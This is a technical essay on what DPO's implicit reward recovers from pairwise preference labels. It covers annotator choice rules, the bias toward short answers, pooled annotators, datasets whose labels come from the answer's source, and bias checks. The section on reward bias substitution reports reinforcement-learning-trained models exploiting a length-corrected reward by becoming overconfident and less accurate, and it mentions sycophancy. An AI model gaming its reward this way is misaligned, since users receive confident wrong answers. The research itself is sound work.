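When DPO recovers a judge's rewards, they predict which of two answers the judge will choose, but not how often the judge would like to see each answer. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) shows that inferring this frequency depends on how we assume annotators choose, and that the same labels fit more than one assumption.

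### The annotator's preference distribution

Their starting point is the Luce choice rule, from mathematical psychology. It supposes that a person has a probability distribution $p^*$ over the possible answers and chooses between two of them in proportion to their probabilities:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2)}.$$

Dumoulin and colleagues call $p^*$ the annotator's implicit preference distribution. Nobody observes it directly, and the annotator need not be able to write answers that follow it. The rule is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log p^*$ as the reward, so it interprets rewards as log-probabilities without restricting the labels any more than Bradley-Terry already does.

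A reward model fitted to such labels converges to $\log p^*$ plus a constant, so exponentiating the rewards and rescaling the results to sum to one gives $p^*$. In the three-answer example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the preference distribution is 0.09 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.67 for C. Dumoulin and colleagues checked the result with a synthetic annotator whose $p^*$ had two peaks on a line from −10 to 10. A small network trained on 32,768 comparisons between random points reproduced both peaks.

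People may not choose by the Luce rule, so the paper extends the result to a family of choice equations. Each option gets a score

$$\Omega_p(y)=f(y)\log p(y)+g(y),\qquad f(y)>0,$$

and the probability of choosing one option over another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. The function $f$ sets how strongly choices respond to log-probability, and $g$ adds a bonus or handicap that has nothing to do with $p$. The Luce rule has $f=1$ and $g=0$.

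The theorem for this family is that if an annotator and a model share the same $f$ and $g$, and every pair has some chance of being compared, the best-fitting model is exactly $p^*$. This holds because the model can predict every choice correctly only if its scores equal the annotator's up to a constant $c$, so $p^*(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{c/f(y)}$. If $c$ were positive, $p^*$ would exceed the model's probability on every answer, which is impossible because both sum to one. A negative $c$ fails for the same reason, so $c$ is zero.

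### Two annotators with identical labels

DPO's score, $\beta\log\pi_\theta-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the member of the family with $f=\beta$ and $g=-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. An annotator who used the same rule would favour answers that are more probable under $p^*$ than under the reference. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that people might choose this way if they judge relative improvement and correct for the reference's existing fluency. If annotators do follow this rule, the theorem applies and the policy recovers $p^*$.

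Now suppose that the annotator judges answers absolutely, by the Luce rule, while the developer still trains with DPO. The best fit sets $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equal to $\log p^*$ plus a constant, which gives

$$\pi_\theta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;p^*(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy is the reference multiplied by a sharpened or flattened copy of the preference distribution. With a beta of 1, the two assumptions give the following results for the three answers.

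| Answer | Reference | DPO policy | $p^*$ if judged relative to the reference | $p^*$ if judged absolutely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Both judges choose C over B 73 per cent of the time. For the relative judge, C is 3.43 times as probable under $p^*$ as under the reference and B is 1.26 times as probable, so the odds are 2.72 to 1. The absolute judge uses only the probabilities under $p^*$, which are 0.67 for C and 0.24 for B and give the same odds. Collecting more comparisons of C with B therefore wouldn't help distinguish the two judges.

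The implicit reward predicts the winner of a comparison equally well in both cases, but the policy suits only the relative judge. It already produces answers in the proportions that judge wants, with B ahead. The absolute judge would want C about twice as often as the policy produces it, and the reference keeps the policy from producing C more often.

Two independent sources could also have produced these labels without any judge. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that this is true of any preferences that satisfy the Bradley-Terry model.

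A weakness of the relative reading, not shown in the table, is that it requires the annotator's choices to respond to the log-ratio with strength beta, a number the developer picks. If we retrain on the same labels with a beta of 0.1, the relative reading puts more than 99.9 per cent of $p^*$ on C, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Under the absolute reading, $p^*$ stays at 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 for any beta, and only the policy sharpens. An annotator who judges relative to the reference but with strength 1 fits neither case. At a beta of 0.1, the policy becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{10}$, the same exaggeration that DPO produces with two sources. Exact recovery of $p^*$ is therefore unlikely even if real datasets do encode relative judgements, because beta would have to match the annotators' strength by chance.

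Dumoulin and colleagues tested the product formula with a synthetic Luce annotator. The reference was a broad bell curve centred on zero, and $p^*$ had a narrow peak at −2.5 and a wider one at 2.5. They trained with DPO at betas of 1, 4 and 16, and the resulting curves matched the formula each time. Since the reference is equally high at both peaks, the formula makes the policy 2.7 times as dense at the left peak as at the right when beta is 1. The ratio falls to 1.3 when beta is 4 and 1.06 when beta is 16, where the annotator has almost no influence. At the usual beta of 0.1, it would be about 18,000. The experiment confirms the formula in one dimension, but only for betas far higher than language model developers use.

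The paper also gives a choice equation that would blend the two distributions as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,(p^*)^{\alpha}$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 would move the policy from the reference to $p^*$. In DPO's product, by contrast, the reference has an exponent of 1 at every beta.

### Why the Luce rule favours short answers

Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so any particular long text is very improbable, even under a distribution that produces mostly long texts. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token text is 1,024 times as probable as a 20-token one. An annotator who followed the Luce rule would almost always choose the shorter text.

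To measure the effect, Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as the $p^*$ of a synthetic annotator. This annotator chose sentences of at most 20 tokens over sentences of at least 30 tokens 97 per cent of the time. They argue that this preference is unrealistic, and point out that real annotators slightly prefer longer answers.

Their alternative replaces $p^*(y)$ in the Luce rule with $p^*(y)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With this rule, the same synthetic annotator chose the short sentence only 5 per cent of the time. The length-normalised rule has $f=1/|y|$ and $g=0$, so the theorem covers it, provided the model in training also uses the rule.

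DPO doesn't divide its implicit reward by answer length. If annotators choose by the length-normalised rule and a developer trains with DPO, the policy converges to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ times $(p^*)^{1/(\beta|y|)}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 0.5 for a 20-token answer and 0.05 for a 200-token answer, so each token's probability under $p^*$ has a tenth of the influence in the longer answer.

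The length problem is also a reason not to think of $p^*$ as the distribution an annotator would want answers drawn from. Suppose someone likes good long answers and good short answers equally. Under the plain Luce rule, $p^*$ must give every such answer the same probability. There are vastly more possible long answers than short ones, so nearly all of the probability would go to long answers, even though this person doesn't prefer them.

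### Iced coffee, hot coffee and lukewarm coffee

Preference datasets usually pool labels from many people. Dumoulin and colleagues simulate this with two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. Their favourite temperatures are −2.5 and 2.5 on an arbitrary scale. In each comparison, one annotator chooses between two random temperatures. The hot-coffee drinker answers 60 per cent of the time, and the dataset doesn't record who answered.

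A single person who liked both hot and iced coffee would choose hot coffee over lukewarm 96 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, the hot-coffee drinker makes that choice just as often, but the iced-coffee drinker always takes the lukewarm cup because it is colder, so hot coffee is chosen only 57 per cent of the time. A model trained as if all the labels came from one annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker enjoys.

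As a simplification, if both drinkers always chose the cup nearer to their favourite, then against a random alternative the iced favourite would win 70 per cent of the time, the lukewarm cup 75 per cent and the hot favourite 80 per cent. Moving the temperature towards one drinker's favourite gains wins with that drinker but loses nearly as many with the other, so the fitted score is almost flat between the two favourites.

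The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues built one synthetic annotator from a model of short sentences and another from a model of long ones, and had them label 32,768 pairs using the length-normalised rule. A language model trained on the pooled labels produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's model did. When a single annotator that preferred both short and long sentences labelled the pairs, the trained model produced both. Fitting two preference distributions at once separated the coffee drinkers without any record of who they were, but it failed on the sentences. It also requires knowing the number of groups in advance.

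### What a pooled score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". The annotator's identity is one example. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so if all answers are compared with the same mix of other answers, the scores and the win rates give the same ranking.

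*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the theorem to DPO's implicit reward and gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, so its implicit reward is the highest, by 0.01.

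The order changes because votes are a poor measure of how strongly a reader feels. A response whose reward is higher by 1 gets 73 per cent of a reader's votes, and one whose reward is higher by 3 gets only 95 per cent. *The Sign Estimator* describes more generally how treating a mixed population as one person can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

An answer's Borda count also depends on how often it is compared with each of the other answers. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited labels and everyone's preferences unchanged. The paper also estimates rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 20 per cent of these questions, changing how often each option is sampled could alter the ranking.

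The order of the fitted scores can depart even from the Borda order if different answers face different opponents. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines outcome-predicting models trained on comparisons in which the outcome that occurred always wins. When most of the candidates came from the model's own predictions, the order departed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. The fitted scores, converted to probabilities, put an average of 37.9 percentage points on outcomes that never occurred, so an answer's win rate is a poor guide to its frequency.

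Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single fitted reward as that of a "mythical user". They study the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. For DPO with no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply users' choices respond to utility. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially. These worst-case results do not measure how much utility is lost on a typical dataset.

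*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* relabelled real dialogues using three synthetic types that preferred long, short and medium-length texts, then trained Llama-3-8B on the labels without identifying which type gave each one. The implicit reward agreed with the average reward of the three types on 67.4 per cent of test pairs. With labels on which all three types agreed, and a loss function adjusted to match, the figure was 71.7 per cent. An explicit reward model scored 89.6 and 93.9 per cent on the same two tasks. Pooling the types therefore lowered agreement by about 4 points with either kind of reward, and most of the implicit reward's shortfall had another cause.

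The paper also proves that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. *DPO with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025) proposes EM-DPO, a method for finding hidden types of annotator during training, but the types can be identified only under additional assumptions. *MixDPO* (2026) instead learns a distribution of preference strengths. This distribution stays wide on datasets with conflicting judgements, so developers can use its width as a warning sign, although it doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

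### What to find out about a dataset

What preference labels express depends first on the question that annotators answered. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the source of the dialogues in the original DPO experiments, contains one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the choice of question as hidden context. A detailed reply to a dangerous request can win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness, so an implicit reward trained on both sets mixes the two criteria in proportions that depend on the data.

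Who answered also matters, as does whether each label carries an annotator ID. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that annotators' demographic make-up, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement all change how a trained model behaves. Working conditions might matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that if stress moved raters' preference for one kind of answer from 50 to 53 per cent, the fitted reward for such answers would rise by 0.12. At a beta of 0.1, that would multiply the policy's odds of giving them by 3.3. They have no direct evidence that stress affects preference raters in this way, and datasets often lack the records needed to check, such as rater IDs and what each rater had seen before.

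Annotators disagree often enough that the way a dataset handles disagreement can change the score. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets. They set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, and found that annotators favoured opposite answers in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. In the disagreements they examined by hand, the most frequent cause was how much detail people wanted. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it showed more consensus than there was among the annotators.

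Many developers keep only the majority vote, which inflates the margins. If 73 per cent of people prefer C to B, a majority of three annotators will prefer C 82 per cent of the time, and the fitted margin rises from 1 to 1.53. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models, even those trained on every individual label, predicted similar gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair.

Ties need a separate check because the standard DPO loss cannot use them (*TODO*, 2024), so a developer has to drop them or force a choice. Dropping them may change the mix of prompts. In votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest questions and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones.

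Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when annotators must choose between two answers, an even split can come from two firm camps, from people who waver, or from people who have no preference and pick at random. Anonymous labels look identical in all these cases. Asking the same annotators again reveals the camps, because each person would repeat their own choice even though different people would disagree half the time. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference. So far Saravanan and colleagues have tested their estimates only on synthetic data, but their design needs repeated questions and an option to abstain on only a small part of a dataset.

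## Telling a preference from a difference of source

Advice about annotators applies only where somebody compared the answers. In many preference datasets nobody did, because the developer took the preferred answers from one writer or model and the rejected answers from another. *DCRM* (2025) groups common datasets by whether both answers in a pair come from the same source, and by whether a reward model labels each pair or a fixed ranking of the sources determines which answer is preferred. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs uses a fixed ranking. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote the dataset's preferred answers and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the rejected ones. The score DPO fits to such pairs is a log-ratio between the two sources.

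### A list that nobody judged

Suppose that 80 per cent of the preferred answers contain a bulleted list, 20 per cent of the rejected answers do, and the two sources are otherwise alike. An answer with a list then scores log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and an answer without one scores −1.39. The gap of 2.77 corresponds to a probability of 94 per cent, which is just the share of mixed pairs (those with a list in only one answer) in which the list is on the preferred side. It does not show that people choose the list 94 per cent of the time, as it would if the gap measured a preference.

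Suppose a single model writes both answers, using a list half the time, and a judge chooses between them. If the judge picks the list in 55 per cent of the pairs where only one answer has a list, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

The two datasets also differ in how easily someone could guess the labels. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a feature appears in a share $p$ of preferred answers and $q$ of rejected ones, and the sources write independently, someone who sees only that feature guesses correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p-q|$. For the list, this probability is 80 per cent.

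| | Source decides the label | Judge decides, one source |
|---|---|---|
| List preferred in mixed pairs | 94% | 55% |
| Fitted score gap | 2.77 | 0.20 |
| Labels guessed from the list alone | 80% | 52.5% |
| Policy's answers with a list, at beta 0.1 | over 99.9% | 88% |

The last row assumes a reference that uses lists half the time and a policy that reaches the ideal fit. The source difference multiplies the odds of a list by about a trillion, and the judge's mild preference multiplies them by 7.4.

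Real sources also differ in things that matter to people, such as accuracy, so a score made without anyone's judgement can still rank the better answer higher much of the time.

### Scoring with two existing models

The simplest way to exploit a source difference requires no training. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, take two existing language models, one better aligned than the other, and score an answer by

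$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The method's name stands for "density ratio of strong over weak". If the strong model is a DPO policy and the weak one is its reference, the score is DPO's implicit reward without the factor beta. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing both models from the same family to limit differences unrelated to alignment.

One study tested 221 pairs of Llama and Mistral models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which people have verified which answer is better. It measured the gap between the models in each pair with ArenaHard, an automated test of how well a model answers difficult user requests. When the gap was close to zero, the log-ratio was higher for the better answer about 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. Accuracy rose as the gap widened. Many of the pairs share a model, so the trend rests on fewer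 than 221 independent comparisons.

They also tested models from several successive rounds of DPO, in which each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Accuracy was higher with a base model or a supervised fine-tuned one as the denominator than with the previous round's policy. One likely reason is that the log-ratio of the latest policy to the base model includes preferences learned earlier, since it is the sum of the log-ratios from every round and from supervised fine-tuning.

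But a wider gap did not always help. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for three combinations of Mistral-7B models and, for comparison, the best explicit reward model trained from the same family.

| Score | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 |
| DPO over supervised | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
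| Explicit reward model | 96.6 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 |

In the first row, neither model had any preference training. Their log-ratio mostly measures how much an answer resembles an assistant's reply, which helps identify the better answer in ordinary chat but is almost no help in safety. The base model is weaker than the supervised one, yet using it as the reference for the DPO model lowered the safety score by about 20 points. The score therefore depends on what the two models differ in, as well as how much they differ.

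Xu and colleagues steered the score by adding written criteria to the prompt that both models read. Safety guidelines raised the safety score to 91.0, and guidelines for code and mathematics raised the reasoning score to 89.7. When another model chose the guidelines for each prompt, the overall score was 82.6, compared with 80.4 for the explicit reward model. When they asked the DPO model to judge the pairs directly, it did no better than chance.

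The choice of models mattered even more when the log-ratio was used to label training data. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used each score to form pairs, and trained the model on them with SimPO. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 39.9 per cent when the log-ratio compared the DPO model with the supervised model, but only to 23.3 per cent when it compared the supervised model with the base model. Labels from ArmoRM, a stronger explicit reward model, raised it to 55.2 per cent. Applying the safety guidelines to every prompt made the trained model's answers 50 per cent longer than the original model's. Its raw win rate was 44.7 per cent, but its length-adjusted win rate was only 30.0 per cent.

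### Demonstrations against the model's own answers

SPIN, the method that treats demonstrations as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected, repeats this comparison in rounds. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each round the current model $p_t$ answers the prompts of a demonstration dataset, and the next model learns to distinguish those answers from the demonstrations. Under an ideal fit,

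$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ has the role of beta, so a value of 1 matches the demonstrations in one round and smaller values overshoot. Taking logs shows that each round multiplies the remaining log-ratio to the demonstrations by $1-1/\lambda$ (apart from a constant), which is −9 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Exact fits would therefore move further away every round, and Chen and colleagues note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable.

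The SPIN paper proves that training can settle only when the model's distribution equals that of the demonstrations. At that point the log-ratio between successive models is zero for every answer, although some answers are still better than others. A SPIN score therefore approaches zero as training succeeds. Xiao and colleagues, whose closely related method also uses only demonstrations, call the log-ratio of the demonstration distribution to the current model's an "auxiliary reward".

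Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human responses, but in their experiments the text came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The starting model was a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on that data. Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 UltraChat prompts raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round roughly matched DPO training on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

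One of their examples shows how quality and source can mix. A user asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The original model gives precise percentages, probably invented. The demonstration says it lacks current data, then suggests buses. After one round, the model also begins by saying it lacks the latest statistics. The new answer is more honest, but it also opens the way OpenAI's assistants often did. A score trained on this pair would reward both the honesty and the style of opening, and we can't tell from the pair which one a reader would value.

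### Larger models over smaller ones

Another way to avoid paying for judgements is to always prefer the answer from the larger of two models. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when both are worse than its own. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was built with much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised the average to 63.0.

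Across 21 datasets, each from a different pair of Qwen models, the benefit grew with the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The two datasets that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, making the rejected answer less likely suppresses good behaviour. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers. In Geng and colleagues' tests, however, that quality stopped mattering much once it reached the level of the model in training.

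The most revealing experiment tested formatting alone. It trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. The model then wrote 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed it wrote 1.1, and with three headings on both sides it wrote 6.1. Neither source produced answers with 81 headings, so their density ratio is undefined there. The model had generalized from a preference for three headings over two to a rule that more is better. A score trained on two sources can generalize in the same way from any habit that differs between them.

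Geng and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified setting, in which a linear classifier (the student) learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. The student improves if the useful signal from the accuracy gap exceeds a term that measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In high dimensions, the two rarely line up if the teachers are chosen at random. Language-model teachers are not randomly chosen, though, and a student that already uses too many lists may well learn from a teacher with the same habit.

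Curci and colleagues tested the recipe on more models and found much less benefit. They started with an existing dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and had pairs of models from a single family answer its prompts again. The original dataset improved every model they trained. When they instead trained the models to prefer Qwen3-4B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's, half got worse and the others gained little or nothing. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks with the original data, but lost an average of 0.14 with the single-pair datasets.

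During training, however, the single-pair data looked better, with ranking accuracy about 27 per cent higher and larger margins. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to recognise the generator. Their results don't directly contradict those of Geng and colleagues, because they trained different models and used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. The original data also had both a judge and more generators, so either could explain its advantage.

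To separate the two, Curci and colleagues built a dataset from nine generators, which they ranked by benchmark score instead of using a judge. Three of the four models they trained improved more with this dataset than with single pairs. Gemma2-2B's average gain, for instance, rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. Judged data still gave much better results, so variety among the generators seems to help without replacing judgement.

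### When a source difference is enough

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work out when training on two sources leads to the policy that a developer wants. They start from the change that the reference has to undergo to become the target policy $\pi^{*}$, and represent it as a distribution:

$$q(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

This distribution, $q$, is called the differential information distribution. If the target differs from the reference only in being more likely to write safe answers, $q$ gives safe answers more probability than unsafe ones, and gives equally safe answers equal probability, however common they were under the reference. In the three-answer example, with the earlier optimal policy as the target, $q$ equals the absolute judge's preference distribution, which gives C a probability of 0.67.

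Suppose now that the preferred answers come from the reference itself, which is roughly true when developers first fine-tune it on those answers, and that the rejected answers come from another model $\pi_l$. Won and colleagues prove that DPO recovers the target if

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Under the power-law condition, the step from the rejected source to the reference points in the same direction as the step from the reference to the target, and beta is the ratio of their lengths.

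Solving the condition for the target gives $\pi^{*}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, the policy that DPO reaches with two sources anyway. Almost any rejected source therefore satisfies the condition for some target. The demanding requirement is that this target be the one people want.

In the list example, we can also assume that the preferred source is correct 80 per cent of the time and the rejected source 60 per cent, independently of format. The log-odds of a list then rise by 2.77 from the rejected source to the reference, and those of a correct answer rise by 0.98. Under the power law, the target must also raise the log-odds of a list 2.8 times as much as those of a correct answer. If readers want more correct answers and don't care about lists, no value of beta satisfies the condition.

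Even if the direction is right, the size of the step may be wrong. Won and colleagues turn their condition into a formula for the ideal source of rejected answers, $\pi_l\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^{*})^{\beta}$. In the three-answer example, with a beta of 1, the ideal rejected source has probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. With the usual beta of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09, almost the same as the reference's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two separately trained models are unlikely to be that close, and building the ideal source would require already knowing the target.

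Won and colleagues link the condition to a milder-sounding one, in which the target favours the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than the reference does, and the reference favours it by more than the rejected source does. On any single pair this produces a power law, because any two positive shifts are proportional. But the guarantee for DPO holds only if the exponent is the same on every pair.

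Their synthetic test used policies over a small set of classes. They chose the reference and target first, then constructed the rejected source so that the condition held exactly with beta equal to 1. DPO came closer to the target than SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO did. This supports the theorem, but it can't show how often real sources meet the condition.

For real data, Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on two instruction datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, once with DPO and once with a loss that uses $\beta\log\pi$ without the reference. A separate reward model gave DPO's answers higher scores. They conclude that the labels encode the change from the reference to the target better than they encode the target. The comparison shows that the reference is useful in training, but it doesn't measure the power law, and DPO could have scored higher only because the reference kept its answers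 fluent.

### Checks on source, length and style

The most reliable protection is to have one model write both answers in each pair and a judge label them, because the judge then cannot tell the answers apart by source. Wang and colleagues tried this in safety training with six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each trained model gave a fully harmful reply to 100 dangerous requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 56 per cent when GPT-4o's answers were always preferred to the model's own. It fell to 30 per cent when a reward model chose the best and worst answers from a pool of 11 models, and to 16 per cent when the reward model chose among the model's own answers. Most of the improvement came with the judging, and the rest with the single source. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

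A single source does not remove the judge's own biases. If the reward model likes lists, so will the policy.

A quick way to check an existing dataset is to train a small classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones without seeing the prompts. Without the question, the classifier usually can't detect whether an answer is correct or relevant, but it can detect a source's habits. It can also detect some real quality, such as fluency, so its result needs to be compared with the result on judged pairs from one source. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on answers to school mathematics problems, using only 11 formatting features and excluding length. It ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83 per cent of the time for one pair of models and 100 per cent for another. Wang and colleagues found that a linear classifier almost completely separated GPT-4o's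 answers from a model's own, but that the scores overlapped far more when both answers came from one model. Their safest models came from data with moderate separation. Near-perfect separation suggests a shortcut, and very little separation can mean that the labels carry almost no signal.

The classifier should run separately on each kind of prompt, because a model might use more headings than its rival in mathematics and fewer in conversation, and the two differences could cancel out when averaged across all prompts. Curci and colleagues point out that a language model can detect the kind of prompt and exploit each difference where it applies.

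Regression can show how much of an implicit reward is associated with specific features of the answers. The regression predicts the difference in score between the two answers in each pair from their differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. Using differences within a pair removes the prompt constant and avoids an error documented in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). That paper re-tested a published length correction on five explicit reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the corrected models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than any length bias they had shown before the correction.

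We can infer little about other habits from a small coefficient for length. In Curci and colleagues' data, the preferred answer was longer in 82 per cent of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, but in only 48 per cent of pairs from OLMo 2's 7B and 1B models, and training on the OLMo pairs still gave poor results. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a dataset that paired human-chosen answers with a model's own. The harmful reply rate was 51 per cent before any repair, 49 per cent after they matched average lengths, 60 per cent after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53 per cent after they matched relevance to the prompt. With 100 requests, the standard error is about 5 points, so none of these repairs clearly helped.

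A large coefficient is also ambiguous, because readers may actually like lists. Fresh judgements can settle this if both answers in each pair come from the same source. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5 per cent of the time. A score that only recognised the larger model would therefore have a ranking accuracy of 80.5 per cent on those labels, but only about 50 per cent on pairs written entirely by the larger model.

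Judgements between answers from the same source also give a direct estimate of the preference for a feature. About 400 pairs in which only one answer has a list are enough to distinguish a 55 per cent preference for lists from indifference, and a few dozen would show that the preference is well below 94 per cent. Answers with lists may still tend to have better content, so a stricter test compares two versions of one answer, with and without a list, and keeps the content fixed.

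### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds that a score favours long answers may subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues show that training can then exploit a different weakness, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model. They used either no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and repeated each setting four times. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strong penalty.

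| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and which reward models already tend to score poorly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

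They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof keeps the test data, the reward and the correction the same, and varies only the reference model from which training starts. With one reference the correction works, with another it works but shifts a second bias, with a third it trades one bias for another, and with a fourth it removes something useful. The test results are identical in all four cases, because the correction's effect depends on which answers the policy writes after training, and those are not in the test set. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved.

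The experiment used an explicit reward, but the theory extends to implicit ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a corrected score by optimising against it, either with a short training run or by sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The developer then compares the results before and after the correction, for at least two reference models, on correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The developer would still miss a bias that has moved to a feature not on that list.

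## Checking that the data can determine the reward

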